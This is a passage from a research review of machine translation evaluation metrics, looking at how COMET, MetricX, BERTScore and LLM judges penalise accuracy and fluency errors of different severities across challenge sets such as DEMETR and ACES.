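| One extra copy of the last word | Minor | 1.0 | 99.1% |
| Three extra copies of the last word | Minor | 1.9 | 100% |
| Too general a word | Major | 0.34 | 91.2% |
| Missing phrase | Major | 0.66 | 95.5% |
| Untranslated word | Major | 1.2 | 99.2% |
| Added word that changes the meaning | Critical | 0.41 | 93.3% |

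Even with edits of equal size, COMET deducted about two and a half times as much for the stutter as for the false addition. COMET-QE deducted more than four times as much (0.95 against 0.21), and BLEURT slightly more (1.09 against 0.85). Only BERTScore correctly deducted more for the addition, and the difference was small (0.43 against 0.38 for the stutter). Whether BERTScore penalizes the stutter more than the addition therefore depends on how many times the word is repeated, while COMET's heavier penalty for the stutter does not.

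### Why detection can be nearly perfect when severity is wrong

Detection doesn't depend on how far a score drops, so a program that deducted one point for every word that differs from the correct version would detect every substituted, added or missing word in *DEMETR*. It would also deduct the same amount for a misspelling as for a wrong dose.

Comparing translations within a pair also reveals small score differences. Both versions translate the same sentence in almost the same words, so other influences on the score largely cancel out. COMET therefore ranked 93% of the pairs correctly, even though its average drop for a false addition was less than half a standard deviation.

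Outside a test, nobody has the undamaged version to compare with. If scores follow a bell curve, a translation whose score drops by 0.41 standard deviations because of an error would score below a sound translation of a different sentence only about six times in ten. With the single repeated word, it would do so about three times in four. An evaluator that detects 93% of critical errors when it scores both versions may therefore give little warning of one when it scores a single translation.

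Finding an error and judging its severity also seem to be partly separate abilities. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) reports that both language-model judges and trained human experts often mark a major error but rate its severity too low.

### What *DEMETR* leaves open

*DEMETR* has no critical fluency errors, which also makes it harder to compare severities. All ten critical kinds remove or change content. Of the 13 minor kinds, seven concern spelling, punctuation or capitals, and four concern grammar. The other two are repeated words, which Karpinska and colleagues classify as accuracy errors, although a reader can spot them without the source text.

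An evaluator that deducts a lot for lower case and little for a wrong number may therefore be bad at judging severity, or it may react strongly to visible faults and weakly to changes in meaning. Comparing accuracy errors only with each other does not settle which. COMET deducted slightly more for the false addition (critical) than for an overly general word (major), which is the right order. It deducted far more for an untranslated word, also a major error, but that may be because a Polish word in an English sentence is as visible as a misspelling.

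Some critical errors, such as a changed date, leave the sentence fluent, while others make it obviously ungrammatical, such as the missing subject in "His shows that the administration of hormones can accelerate the maturation". If evaluators notice the ungrammatical sentences more readily, the average for critical errors overstates how well they detect false statements that read fluently.

*DEMETR* also covers only translation into English, mostly of news and informational text. *ACES* (2023), which presents a rival challenge set, acknowledges that humans checked every example in *DEMETR* but claims that its own set covers a broader range of languages and errors. Karpinska and colleagues used versions of COMET from the 2021 WMT comparison, so their figures don't cover current trained metrics or any language-model judge.

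### Newer evaluators

Glushkova, Zerva and Martins (2023), in *BLEU Meets COMET*, reran *DEMETR* on versions of COMET they had retrained. They hoped to combine COMET's better agreement with human ratings with string metrics' sensitivity to changed names and numbers. In their best version, a program aligns the translation with the reference and tags each piece of a word as OK or BAD before COMET scores the text. They compared this with adding artificial errors in names and numbers to the training data.

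| Version of COMET | Critical | Major | Minor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained, no additions | 95.8% | 91.0% | 92.2% |
| Artificial errors in training | 95.5% | 91.7% | 92.1% |
| OK and BAD tags | 96.5% | 93.9% | 96.4% |

The tags raised detection by more than four points for minor errors and by less than one point for critical ones, where there was less room to improve. The artificial errors targeted some of the gravest mistakes but did not raise detection of critical errors at all. Glushkova and colleagues published no sensitivity ratios. There is little reason to expect the tags to improve severity grading, because a BAD tag marks a difference from the reference without showing whether it matters, so a wrong number and an acceptable synonym can get the same tag.

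Google's developers trained MetricX-24 directly on how many points to deduct for certain failures. Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) explain in *MetricX-24* that they had relied on *DEMETR* the year before, but that it lacked several types of failure their metric could not detect. They therefore generated their own faulty translations and labelled each with a penalty on the MQM scale. The penalty was 1 point for a missing final punctuation mark, 5 to 25 for a translation missing a sentence or between 20% and 80% of its words, and the full 25 for a fluent but unrelated sentence.

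They then built a test set modeled on *DEMETR* and used it to compare the new metric with its predecessor. These are the detection rates for the versions that use a reference.

| Failure | MetricX-23 | MetricX-24 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent but unrelated sentence | 88.1% | 99.3% |
| Large part of the text missing | 57.8% | 98.8% |
| Whole translation pasted in twice | 38.1% | 99.1% |
| Final punctuation missing | 66.0% | 83.0% |

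MetricX-23 gave a translation with a large part missing a lower score than the full version only 58% of the time, hardly better than chance. A metric that does well on single missing words can evidently fail to penalize a missing half-sentence. Training on labelled examples largely fixed this. In a variant that also works without a reference, adding the examples alone raised the detection rate from 69% to 96%.

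The artificial examples were even more important for the gravest failure, an empty translation. Without them, that variant ranked an empty translation below a real one in only 51% of pairs. The sensitivity ratio in *DEMETR* would not work for such a metric, though Karpinska and colleagues had checked that their 14 evaluators could distinguish an empty translation from a real one.

Scoring of missing punctuation improved less, and the artificial examples did not help. Juraska and colleagues suspect their own data, because they had removed the punctuation from human references and labelled the results one point short of perfect, although some references had other faults. Small penalties are hard to teach because an error of a few points in the label hardly matters when the right penalty is 25 but can outweigh a penalty of 1.

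In MetricX-24's training data, graver errors now get worse scores, but only for the types of failure on the developers' list. The published test counts how many pairs the metric ranks correctly, so it cannot confirm that the metric penalizes a missing half-sentence more than a missing full stop. *Penalizing Length* provides some encouraging evidence, as MetricX-24 QE responded strongly to major errors and much more weakly to minor ones.

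### When graver errors score higher

Severity inversion means that graver errors lower the score less than lighter ones, or even raise it. The stutter and the wrong number in *DEMETR* are examples of the milder form. MetricX-23 showed the stronger form when translations were pasted in twice. Its detection rate was 38%, and because trained metrics almost never give ties, this means the doubled text usually scored higher than the normal one. How serious the duplication is depends on how the translation is used. Juraska and colleagues planned to give doubled translations the maximum penalty in training, but a patient who reads the same correct instruction twice will still take the right dose.

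A translation in the wrong language is useless to its reader, but MetricX-24 penalised it less than harmless changes in how the text was divided into sentences. Quinjica and colleagues replaced English translations of Classical Chinese with modern Chinese ones. The standardised drop in MetricX-24's score was −1.27, the lowest of the 11 changes they tested, compared with −0.56 for the changes in sentence division. Standardising preserves the order of the drops, though not the zero point, so the lower value means a smaller deduction.

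COMET with a reference, by contrast, penalised the Chinese text more than any other change. The difference may come from the metrics' training data. Juraska and colleagues generated training examples of gibberish, missing text and unrelated sentences, but none of correct content in the wrong language.

### Severity inversion in social media posts

The most striking evidence for severity inversion comes from real translations. In *When Metrics Reward the Worst Translations*, Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,444 posts and comments from a Chinese social media platform, along with English translations by several language models. People rated each translation from 0 to 3 for accuracy, cultural fit and correct formatting, and graded the severity of its errors.

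The writer of one comment asked what something cost, using the word *mǐ*, literally "metre" but also slang for money. The translation reads "Teacher, how many meters of this did you buy?", and xCOMET scored it 0.880 out of 1. The table gives average scores by severity, including those of CometKiwi, a version of COMET that needs no reference.

| Severity of errors | Human rating (0 to 3) | CometKiwi | xCOMET | BERTScore |
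|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.326 | 0.532 | 0.568 | 0.573 |
| Minor | 1.818 | 0.611 | 0.765 | 0.622 |
| Moderate | 1.190 | 0.603 | 0.764 | 0.615 |
| Severe | 0.287 | 0.569 | 0.743 | 0.622 |

The human rating was 88% lower for the severely flawed translations than for the error-free ones, while xCOMET's average was 31% higher. Qiu and colleagues conclude that the metrics reward the worst translations.

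The two middle rows weaken that conclusion. The whole rise came between error-free translations and those with minor errors. From minor to severe errors, xCOMET and CometKiwi scores fell slightly, and BERTScore was the same at both levels. It is fairer to say that these metrics scored the error-free translations unusually low and hardly distinguished among the rest.

The correlations with human ratings also do not fit a pattern of scores rising steadily as translations got worse, since they would then all be negative. BERTScore's was −0.115, but xCOMET's and CometKiwi's were weakly positive, at 0.055 and 0.212, which made those two metrics nearly useless on these posts.

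More importantly, the error-free translations and the severely flawed ones have different source texts, so the two groups can also differ in length, topic, slang and other things that affect a score. The error-free group's lower average may therefore have nothing to do with errors, and it doesn't show that an error raised any translation's score.

Formatting may be one of those reasons. The posts contain technical tags and placeholders, and the study's instructions for the language-model judges require a score of 0 if a translation damages them. If the human raters followed the same rule, some of the lowest ratings reflect a broken tag in an otherwise sound translation, and a high metric score for such a translation would not mean that the metric had missed an error in meaning.

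Qiu and colleagues argue that severe errors on social media mostly come from literal translation, which stays close to the source, and that the metrics give higher scores for this closeness. They describe it as overlap of words with the source, which cannot be quite right, since Chinese and English share almost no words. Word-by-word closeness in meaning is more plausible. It would also explain the low scores of the error-free group, if good translators of slang depart from the wording and the metrics score their translations lower for it. In that case the main fault would be that the metrics score good free translations too low, and scoring bad literal ones too high would be a smaller part of the problem.

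The study does show convincingly that a high xCOMET score did not rule out a bad translation in this material. In 29% of the whole set, xCOMET gave more than 0.7 to a translation that people had rated 0 or 1. The set contains equal numbers of each rating, so this is almost six in ten of all translations with those ratings. Cultural errors made up 26% of the full set and 47% of these overrated translations.

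*Omnilingual MT* (2026), which describes a system for 1,600 languages, compares human and automatic judgments of the same translations. The two agreed in most cases. But when a single wrong word changed the whole meaning, the metrics often scored the sentence much higher than people did, because almost everything else in it was correct. Literal translations also tended to score higher. These observations come from reading examples, without counts, but they match the small drops for wrong numbers in *DEMETR*.

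Minimal pairs could show whether the inversion on social media is real. For each post, a translator would write one literal version that mistranslates the slang and one that conveys the meaning, and the metrics would score both. If "how many meters" regularly scored higher than "how much did it cost", the metrics would be ranking the worse translation first.

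## Are accuracy errors penalised more than fluency errors of the same severity?

Most evaluators penalise accuracy errors more than fluency errors of the same severity, but the gap is moderate. On natural translations, MetricX-24 deducts about 1.5 times as much for one penalty point of accuracy as for one of fluency, and COMET-22 deducts about 1.7 times as much. *DEMETR* cannot separate the effect of error type from that of severity, but two other experiments come closer to doing so. One inserts both types of error at both severities, and the other compares natural translations that differ in only one type of error.

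### All four combinations in one test

*Penalizing Length* ran the crossed test on passages that professionals had translated from English into German or Chinese. Gemini 2.5 Pro inserted one error into the first segment of each passage. Each passage came in five lengths, from one to five segments, with no errors inserted after the first segment. MetricX-24 QE and a version of AutoMQM fine-tuned from Gemini 2.0 scored every passage at every length. The prompts define the four errors as follows.

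| | Accuracy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Mistranslation, omission or addition that alters a key piece of information, in a sentence that stays grammatical | Mistake in grammar, spelling or punctuation that makes the text unnatural and hard to read, though the message is still clear |
| Minor | Slightly wrong word or small omission that leaves the overall meaning intact | Small mistake in grammar, spelling or punctuation that does not disturb the reader |

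With both evaluators, fluency errors had a smaller effect on "score changes" than accuracy errors. The paper plots the scores as curves without giving numbers, so it shows which effect was larger but not the ratio between them. The phrase "score changes" is ambiguous. It could mean that fluency errors lowered scores less, or that they had less effect on how scores changed between the one-segment passage and a longer one, which is how the paper uses the phrase in its main experiment. The paper's explanation, that metrics are generally more sensitive to accuracy errors, fits the first reading better.

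It is also uncertain whether the errors matched in severity. Each prompt has one worked example, a Chinese translation of a Japanese text. In the example of a major fluency error, four short remarks at the start of a conversation run together without punctuation, much as they do in the Japanese. Most readers would forgive that more easily than the example of a major accuracy error, where the translation of a passage about a baseball player's career includes an invented "ninth round". The same invention appears again two sentences later but isn't marked as an error, although the example is meant to contain only one. If Gemini imitated these examples, many "major" fluency errors were milder than the "major" accuracy errors, and even an evaluator that treated both types equally would have deducted less for them.

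For minor errors, the mismatch is reversed. The accuracy example uses "feeding area" for the place where wild squirrels feed, which is hardly an error, while the fluency example is a long and clumsy clause.

### Longer text lowers the score too

The crossed test followed up the experiment with error-free passages, which covered ten target languages and came from translators who could see the whole document. In that experiment, lengthening the passages from one segment to five lowered the MetricX-24 QE score by 4 to 8 points out of 100. The first version of the paper gives drops of 1.5 to 5.6 points for CometKiwi and 1.8 to 8.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro used as a judge.

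On the same 100-point scale, MQM would deduct 4 points for a minor error and 20 for a major one, so adding four segments of sound text lowered the score by up to two-fifths as much as a major error should. MetricX-24 QE gave the five-segment passage a lower score than its first segment in 80% of the 472 documents. The share ranged from 69% for Arabic to 91% for Japanese.

Longer passages give translators more chances to make mistakes. A drop of 4 points would be correct if one in four of the added segments contained an overlooked minor error, and a drop of 8 if one in two did. Such rates are conceivable, though *Penalizing Length* dismisses the possibility. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2026), 13 professional translators assessed English-to-Russian translations, spending a median of more than six minutes on each segment. They gave the human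 reference 9.4 penalty points per segment, nearly the equivalent of two major errors. The passages in *Penalizing Length* come from a later dataset whose editors often rewrote translations completely, so they probably contain fewer errors, though they may still contain some.

A retraining experiment in the same paper makes it more likely that much of the drop is spurious. Long texts in the training data rarely had a perfect score, so a model could learn to expect errors in any long text. The researchers retrained a MetricX QE model to predict errors per unit of length, then multiplied its prediction by the length. Real errors occurring at a steady rate would still have added up under this method, but the drop shrank for passages of more than three segments. The retrained model stayed within 1.5 points of the original on the standard tests of agreement with human scores, so there is little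 sign that it simply overlooks more errors. Giving the evaluator a reference translation also weakens the length effect but doesn't remove it.

### What one penalty point costs

Shayegh and colleagues report effect sizes, which the crossed test lacks. The table shows how far each evaluator's score moved per penalty point in their pairs of natural translations, averaged over five WMT test sets from 2023 and 2024. Only the ratios can be compared across rows. The last column shows how much each ratio could change because the published figures are given to only three decimals.

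| Evaluator | Per accuracy point | Per fluency point | Ratio | Range allowed by rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24 | 0.379 | 0.257 | 1.47 | 1.47–1.48 |
| MetricX-24 QE | 0.300 | 0.207 | 1.45 | 1.44–1.46 |
| COMET-22 | 0.010 | 0.006 | 1.67 | 1.46–1.91 |
| CometKiwi-22 | 0.007 | 0.003 | 2.33 | 1.86–3.00 |
| BLEU | 1.201 | 0.755 | 1.59 | 1.59 |
| chrF | 1.088 | 0.657 | 1.66 | 1.65–1.66 |
| Gemma 3 perplexity | 0.037 | 0.101 | 0.37 | 0.36–0.37 |

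An evaluator that followed MQM exactly would have a ratio of 1. All the metrics in the table except Gemma 3's perplexity penalise accuracy errors more, including BLEU and chrF, which only compare strings. Gemma 3 is a small general language model from Google, and its perplexity measures how unexpected the words of the translation are, without reference to the source. The perplexity changed 2.7 times as much for a fluency point as for an accuracy point. It probably responds to accuracy errors at all because some of them, such as a word left in the source language, also make the text odd.

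The ratios for the COMET family seem imprecise because these metrics score on a scale of roughly 0 to 1, so one penalty point changes the score very little. Given rounding, COMET-22's 0.010 could be anything from 0.0095 to 0.0105, and its 0.006 anything from 0.0055 to 0.0065. These figures alone are not enough to be sure that COMET-22 penalises accuracy errors more heavily, relative to fluency errors, than MetricX-24 does.

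The normalised columns of the same table can settle this, although they estimate how far the score moves when two translations differ by a typical amount in accuracy or fluency, rather than by one point. For MetricX-24, the normalised figures are 0.591 for accuracy and 0.160 for fluency, a ratio of 3.7. The human MQM total has a normalised ratio of 2.5, and dividing 3.7 by 2.5 gives the earlier ratio of about 1.5. The 3.7 therefore doesn't mean that MetricX-24 penalises accuracy errors almost four times as heavily as fluency errors of the same severity.

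The same division works for COMET-22, whose normalised figures have more usable digits. They are 0.593 and 0.142, a ratio of 4.18, and dividing by 2.5 gives 1.67. COMET-22 does put more weight on accuracy relative to fluency than MetricX-24, and CometKiwi-22 puts more still, at about 2.3. Only chrF doesn't fit, because its normalised figures, 0.149 and 0.090, have the same ratio as its raw ones. The 0.149 is probably a mistake, since a value near 0.37 would agree with the rest of the table.

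Shayegh and colleagues also trained several metrics with the MetricX architecture. One was trained only on accuracy penalties and had a ratio of 1.45, almost the same as MetricX-24's, so MetricX-24 favours accuracy about as much as a metric trained without any fluency penalties. Another was trained on the full MQM penalties and had a ratio of 1.25, so the architecture alone evidently doesn't determine how strongly a metric favours accuracy.

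### Why the true gap may be smaller

The comparison of natural translations holds the type of error constant, but not its severity. Translations with at least one fluency error lost an average of 1.4 to 4.2 points for fluency, depending on the test set. Those with at least one accuracy error lost an average of 3.9 to 9.4 points for accuracy. Differences in fluency therefore came mostly from minor errors, while differences in accuracy often included major ones.

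Suppose an evaluator ignores error type and deducts 0.2 for any minor error and 2 for any major one. Minor errors carry one penalty point and major errors five, so it deducts 0.2 per point for minor errors and 0.4 per point for major ones. If the fluency pairs differ only in minor errors and the accuracy pairs only in major ones, its accuracy-to-fluency ratio will be 2. It would look more biased towards accuracy than MetricX-24, although its only fault is that it penalises minor errors too lightly relative to major ones.

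Disagreement between human annotators distorts the ratio in the same direction. In the study by Klubička and colleagues, the two annotators of Croatian translations agreed less often on fluency errors than on accuracy errors. If other annotators would not count half of the marked fluency errors as errors, an evaluator that agrees with them will not deduct for that half. Its average deduction per fluency point will then be half as large, even if it penalises the other half in full.

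Inserted errors avoid the second problem because the researcher knows where they are. They could also avoid the first if someone checked their severity. The crossed test points in the same direction, which makes it more likely that the difference is real, but 1.5 is probably nearer the top of the range than the middle for errors of truly equal severity.

The length effect is also large compared with these penalties. On the 100-point scale used in *Penalizing Length*, MetricX-24 QE's score falls by 1.2 points for each accuracy penalty point and 0.8 for each fluency penalty point. A major error carries five penalty points, so a major accuracy error would lower the score by about 6 points and a major fluency error by about 4, whereas MQM would deduct 20 for either. Adding four segments of error-free text lowers the score by 4 to 8 points. The error estimates are rough averages over noisy pairs,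 and an error inserted into an otherwise unchanged translation may well have a larger effect. Still, someone who sees a low score for a long page cannot tell whether it reflects a serious grammatical breakdown or only the page's length.

### Rankings and correlations

An evaluator that penalises one type of error more per penalty point may not show the same preference when it ranks whole systems. In 26% to 33% of the system pairs in the five test sets, one system had the better accuracy score and the other the better fluency score. Shayegh and colleagues counted how often each evaluator ranked the more accurate system first.

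| Evaluator | More accurate system ranked first |
|---|---|
| Human MQM total | 86% |
| CometKiwi-22 XXL | 78% |
| COMET-22 | 67% |
| MetricX-24 | 64% |
| Gemma 3 perplexity | 38% |

MetricX-24 appears to favour accuracy less than the human total does here, although it deducts relatively more for each accuracy point. The human total favours the more accurate system because the systems in these sets differ more in accuracy than in fluency. An automated evaluator also makes random mistakes, which pull its percentage towards the 50% expected by chance. A figure of 64% therefore doesn't show that MetricX-24 weighs accuracy and fluency evenly.

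Results also vary widely around the average. In the English–German set from 2023, MetricX-24 ranked the more accurate system first in 94% of the 17 conflicting pairs. In the 2024 set for the same languages, it did so in only 42% of 38 pairs. Sensitivity varies just as much within a type of error. In their Classical Chinese test, Quinjica and colleagues found no metric that was reliable for every category of error. All the metrics preferred the original translation to one with its words shuffled, but they had trouble with wrong tenses, substituted titles, and old words translated in their modern sense. An evaluator can therefore penalise accuracy errors more on average and still barely penalise a particular mistranslation.

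An earlier study, *IndicMT Eval* (Sai, Dixit and colleagues, 2022), shares some researchers with *Perturbation CheckLists*. They collected 7,000 translations from English into Tamil, Gujarati, Hindi, Marathi and Malayalam, produced mostly by seven translation systems, and language experts marked the errors and their severity. To separate the error types, the researchers drew equal numbers of segments with only accuracy errors and segments with only fluency errors. They then measured how well each metric's ranking of the segments matched the human ranking, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones.

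Sai and colleagues tested 16 metrics, most of which matched the human order better for accuracy errors than for fluency errors. This is not enough to support their conclusion that the metrics capture accuracy errors well but fail on fluency errors. A metric could deduct heavily for every fluency error and still have a low correlation because it put the segments in the wrong order. The correlation could also be low if the fluency-only segments contained mostly mild errors, since their human scores would be close together and small disagreements could change the order. Even two human annotators reached a tau of only 0.52 to 0.61 on the whole dataset.

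The study is still useful because it covers Indian languages that the other experiments leave out. These languages have many word endings and relatively free word order, so a metric with little training in them could easily confuse a grammatical mistake with an acceptable way of arranging the sentence. The researchers fine-tuned COMET on their own annotations, which raised its average correlation with human scores, but they did not report whether it handled fluency errors any better.

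### A sensible priority, up to a point

Accuracy errors usually do more harm than fluency errors. In the English–Russian study, translators graded severity from 1 to 5, and errors of meaning averaged 3.89 and errors of form 2.74. Popov and colleagues call the emphasis on accuracy historically justified, because people have traditionally seen preserving meaning as the most basic requirement of a translation.

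Accuracy errors are also harder for readers to notice. *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (Shayegh and Kazemi, 2026) cites a 2018 pilot study by Martindale and Carpuat as evidence that fluency affects users' trust independently of accuracy. If so, a hospital has good reason to penalise a fluent sentence that gives the wrong dose more heavily than a scrambled sentence.

However, these are mostly arguments for penalising more serious errors more, and the severity grade already does that. An annotator who marks "no fewer than" as major has already counted the harm. An evaluator that deducts another 50% because the error concerns accuracy counts some of that harm twice, and it may deduct the same extra 50% for "cup" instead of "glass". The extra deduction could make up for the missing critical level in the research version of MQM if it applied to the dangerous errors. But it is an average over all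 accuracy errors, and in *DEMETR* wrong numbers lowered scores less than harmless repetitions did. A hospital that chose an evaluator because it penalises accuracy errors more would get stricter scoring of mistranslations in general, but no assurance that this would include wrong doses.

The heavier penalty for accuracy errors does the most harm where readers care about style. The two German translations of "I issued you a refund of the book" from the study by Lim and colleagues have equal MQM totals, because the everyday one lost 2 points for accuracy and the formal one lost 2 points for fluency. At MetricX-24's average rates, the everyday version would lose 0.76 points and the formal one 0.51. A company that used the metric to choose between candidate replies would tend to send customers the formal one, even in a friendly chat.

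The English–Russian study shows a similar effect at the level of whole systems. The experts gave accuracy and fluency separate scores from 1 to 100 and also marked errors. Popov and colleagues calculated an MQM penalty from the marked errors. These are the results for the human translation and two of the systems.

| Translation | Accuracy | Fluency | MQM penalty per segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubformer | 83.65 | 84.08 | 8.21 |
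| Human reference | 80.81 | 87.08 | 9.38 |
| Claude 3.5 | 82.39 | 78.80 | 9.27 |

The human translation was slightly less accurate than Claude 3.5's and much more fluent, yet the MQM penalty puts Claude 3.5 narrowly ahead. When the accuracy and fluency ratings are weighted equally, the human translation and Dubformer both score 83.9. If accuracy counts 1.5 times as much as fluency, Dubformer leads by half a point. A publisher of novels who relied on such a score would prefer the machine and could not tell from the score that the human wrote better Russian. Popov and colleagues suggest that literary texts, social media posts and other informal writing may benefit from putting fluency before perfect accuracy.

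They also found about twice as many fluency errors as accuracy errors, 3.0 per segment against 1.6. The fluency errors were milder but still accounted for more than half of the total severity. Much of the remaining room for improvement among the leading systems of 2024 was therefore in fluency, which affects most metrics less than accuracy does. The study covers one language pair, and most of its researchers work at Yandex, whose system came sixth of eight for accuracy and third for fluency. Giving fluency more weight would improve that system's ranking. Rating accuracy and fluency separately is still a sound idea, because readers can apply their own weights.

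Shayegh has moved towards the same view. The 2025 study tried to remove the part of the lean towards accuracy that comes from the choice of test systems, and called this debiasing. Shayegh and Kazemi drop that aim, arguing that nobody knows the true mix of translation systems, so nobody can say how much of the lean is a distortion. They propose that people comparing evaluators set the balance between accuracy and fluency deliberately, which matters most in sensitive fields.

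This helps a user choose an evaluator, but it can't change how a finished metric scores a text. A law firm or publisher could apply its own weights afterwards only if the evaluator lists errors by type, as GEMBA-MQM and AutoMQM do, and has labelled them correctly.

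## Which kinds of accuracy error do evaluators miss?

Evaluators most often miss accuracy errors that leave the sentence fluent and close to the correct translation, such as a wrong number, an invented detail or a wrong title. Some trained metrics also give high scores to a good translation in the wrong language. Evaluators catch omissions much more reliably.

### How ACES tests for accuracy errors

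The broadest test of accuracy errors is ACES, a challenge set with 36,476 examples in 146 language pairs. In *Machine Translation Meta Evaluation through Translation Accuracy Challenge Sets*, Moghe, Fazla and colleagues (2024) divide its errors into 68 kinds, which they call phenomena. They focused on accuracy because machine translations have become more fluent and accuracy errors can be dangerous in medicine and law.

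Each example has a source, a reference, a good translation and an incorrect one. An evaluator passes if it scores the good translation higher. The two translations can differ in much of their wording, and the good one may contain errors as long as it is better than the incorrect one.

Some categories make the task harder by copying the reference and damaging one word, while wording the good translation differently. The tablet instruction would look like this:

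| Version | English text |
|---|---|
| Reference | Take no more than two tablets with a glass of water after dinner. |
| Good | After your evening meal, swallow at most two tablets with a glass of water. |
| Incorrect | Take no more than ten tablets with a glass of water after dinner. |

The translation with the overdose shares 12 of its 13 words with the reference, in the same order, so an evaluator that relies on shared wording will choose it. In *DEMETR*, the sound and damaged versions are equally close to the reference apart from the error, so the same evaluator could pass that test.

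Moghe and colleagues score each category with a measure similar to Kendall's tau:

τ = (correct − incorrect) ÷ (correct + incorrect),

where "correct" counts the examples in which the good translation scores higher, and "incorrect" counts all the others, including ties. The result runs from −1 to 1. It is the detection rate on another scale, since detection rate = (1 + τ) / 2. A τ of 0 means 50%, and a τ of 0.7 means 85%.

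They then combine the categories into a single ACES-Score:

The ACES-Score is a weighted sum of an evaluator's τ scores on ten error categories. Addition, omission, mistranslation, overtranslation and undertranslation each have a weight of 5. Untranslated, do not translate, real-world knowledge and wrong language each have a weight of 1, and punctuation has a weight of 0.1.

The maximum ACES-Score is 29.1. Its weights of 5, 1 and 0.1 come from MQM, but they do not always reflect how harmful an error is. Moghe and colleagues give a weight of 1 to text in the wrong language, because language-detection software or a human editor can easily spot it, and to errors of real-world knowledge, because they do not expect metrics to have such knowledge. They warn against drawing conclusions from the ACES-Score alone. Like any detection rate, the score also does not measure how many points an evaluator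 deducts.

### What evaluators detected

Moghe and colleagues ran ACES on metrics entered in the WMT comparisons of 2022 and 2023. The table shows detection rates calculated from the average results of 24 metrics from 2022.

| Category | Weight | Example of the error | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not translate | 1 | The song title "The Toxic Waltz" put into German | 87% |
| Omission | 5 | "Column-shaped" missing from a description of a tornado | 86% |
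| Punctuation | 0.1 | All commas deleted | 79% |
| Untranslated | 1 | A sentence left in the source language | 70% |
| Mistranslation | 5 | A wrong number, pronoun or idiom | 69% |
| Overtranslation | 5 | "Film" becomes "cinema verite" | 66% |
| Addition | 5 | "Selection" becomes "selection of child-friendly options" | 65% |
| Real-world knowledge | 1 | "Was murdered" becomes "was attacked" instead of "died" | 64% |
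| Undertranslation | 5 | "Son" becomes "male offspring" | 58% |
| Wrong language | 1 | Catalan instead of Spanish | 54% |

The metrics detected 86% of omissions but 65% of additions, and readers may also find additions harder to notice. For example, someone who reads that a city's "selection of child-friendly options" has grown has no reason to suspect that the source doesn't mention children.

The low rates for overtranslation and undertranslation partly reflect the copied references. BLEU scored the good translation higher in only 8% of overtranslation examples and 7% of undertranslation examples, compared with about 50% expected by chance. It did worse than chance because the incorrect translation nearly always shares more words with the reference.

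Some of the supposed errors are also questionable. Moghe and colleagues made undertranslations automatically, by replacing a noun with a broader term from a dictionary database. One replacement turns "John's son" into "John's male offspring", which is clumsy English but means the same. An evaluator that prefers this version to a freer rewording may have made a reasonable choice.

In the wrong-language examples, the incorrect translation conveys the right meaning, so a metric that compares only meaning has little basis for rejecting it. Its words are also often similar to those of the correct translation, because Moghe and colleagues paired languages that are closely related or use the same script.

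An evaluator's training can also change which errors it misses. WMT 2022 included two MetricX models in each of two sizes, XL and XXL. In each size, one model was trained on direct assessments (people's overall quality ratings) and the other on MQM marks. The results below are again detection rates. "Numbers and names" also includes wrong dates, wrong units and nonsense words, a group that Moghe and colleagues call hallucinations.

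| MetricX model | Numbers and names | Addition | Omission | Wrong language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XL, direct assessments | 75% | 70% | 93% | 76% |
| XL, MQM | 84% | 36% | 84% | 44% |
| XXL, direct assessments | 77% | 65% | 92% | 63% |
| XXL, MQM | 86% | 45% | 77% | 34% |

At both sizes, the models trained on MQM were better at numbers and names and worse at everything else in the table. The XL model trained on MQM scored the translation with invented content higher in nearly two-thirds of cases. The training sets differed in more than the rating method, so the table doesn't prove that MQM marks were the cause. But it shows that a developer can make a model better at detecting some errors and worse at detecting others without changing its size.

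The 2023 comparison, the latest that Moghe and colleagues report, covered 33 metrics, and again none won every category. CometKiwi and KG-BERTScore, neither of which uses a reference, had the best overall scores. The two years are not exactly comparable, because unchanged metrics gave different results on about 7% of the examples. Moghe and colleagues suspect that the organisers had processed double quotation marks differently.

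ACES also tested language models as judges. GEMBA-DA, which asks a model for a score from 0 to 100, used a GPT-3.5 model and did no better than string-overlap metrics. Without a reference, it scored the good translation higher in only 10% of addition examples. ACES counts ties as failures, and GEMBA-DA probably gave both translations the same round number in many of the other examples. These models are several generations old, so their results are weak evidence about current judges.

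### Numbers and names

At WMT 2021, changed numbers had not seemed to be a serious problem for most neural metrics. The organisers had changed a number in an alternative translation and compared the result with the unchanged version. Moghe and colleagues considered this too easy and built a test with three levels, using both numbers and names:

1. The good translation is an alternative to the reference, and the incorrect one is the same alternative with a changed number or name.
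2. The incorrect translation is the reference with a changed number or name, and the good one is worded very much like the reference.
3. The incorrect translation is made in the same way, but the good one is worded very differently from the reference.

The table of tablet instructions above is an example of the third level. To pass each higher level, an evaluator must penalize the error more heavily relative to harmless differences in wording. An evaluator that deducts only a tiny amount for a wrong number can pass the first level every time and fail the third.

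COMET-20 detected 51% of errors in the whole hallucination group, which is no better than chance. COMET-22 detected 73% in the 2022 comparison but only 56% in 2023. The 2022 entry was trained on direct assessments and MQM marks, while the publicly available COMET-22 was trained only on direct assessments. The 2023 run probably used the public version. If so, the COMET-22 that people can download is much weaker on numbers and names than the 2022 entry.

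Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, exposed COMET's weakness without deciding in advance which errors to insert. They let COMET choose translations and looked at what it chose. Their method, minimum Bayes risk decoding, works as follows:

1. A translation system produces many different translations of one source sentence.
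2. COMET scores each candidate repeatedly, using the other sampled translations in turn as if they were references.
3. The candidate with the highest average score becomes the output.

In symbols, the score of a candidate *h* is

score(*h*) = average of COMET(source, *h*, *r*) over all sampled translations *r*.

Mistakes in individual samples are supposed to cancel out. If eight of ten samples contain "two tablets" and two contain "ten tablets", a candidate with "ten" differs from most of the others and should lose, but it will lose only if COMET deducts enough for the difference.

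Suppose a smooth candidate with "ten" would score 0.90 against every sample if the numbers matched, a clumsier one with "two" would score 0.85, and a mismatched number lowers the score by 0.02. The smooth candidate disagrees with eight of the ten samples, so its average is 0.90 − 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.884. The clumsier one disagrees with two, so its average is 0.85 − 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.846. COMET therefore selects the overdose, even though it would score "ten" below "two" if the translations were otherwise identical.

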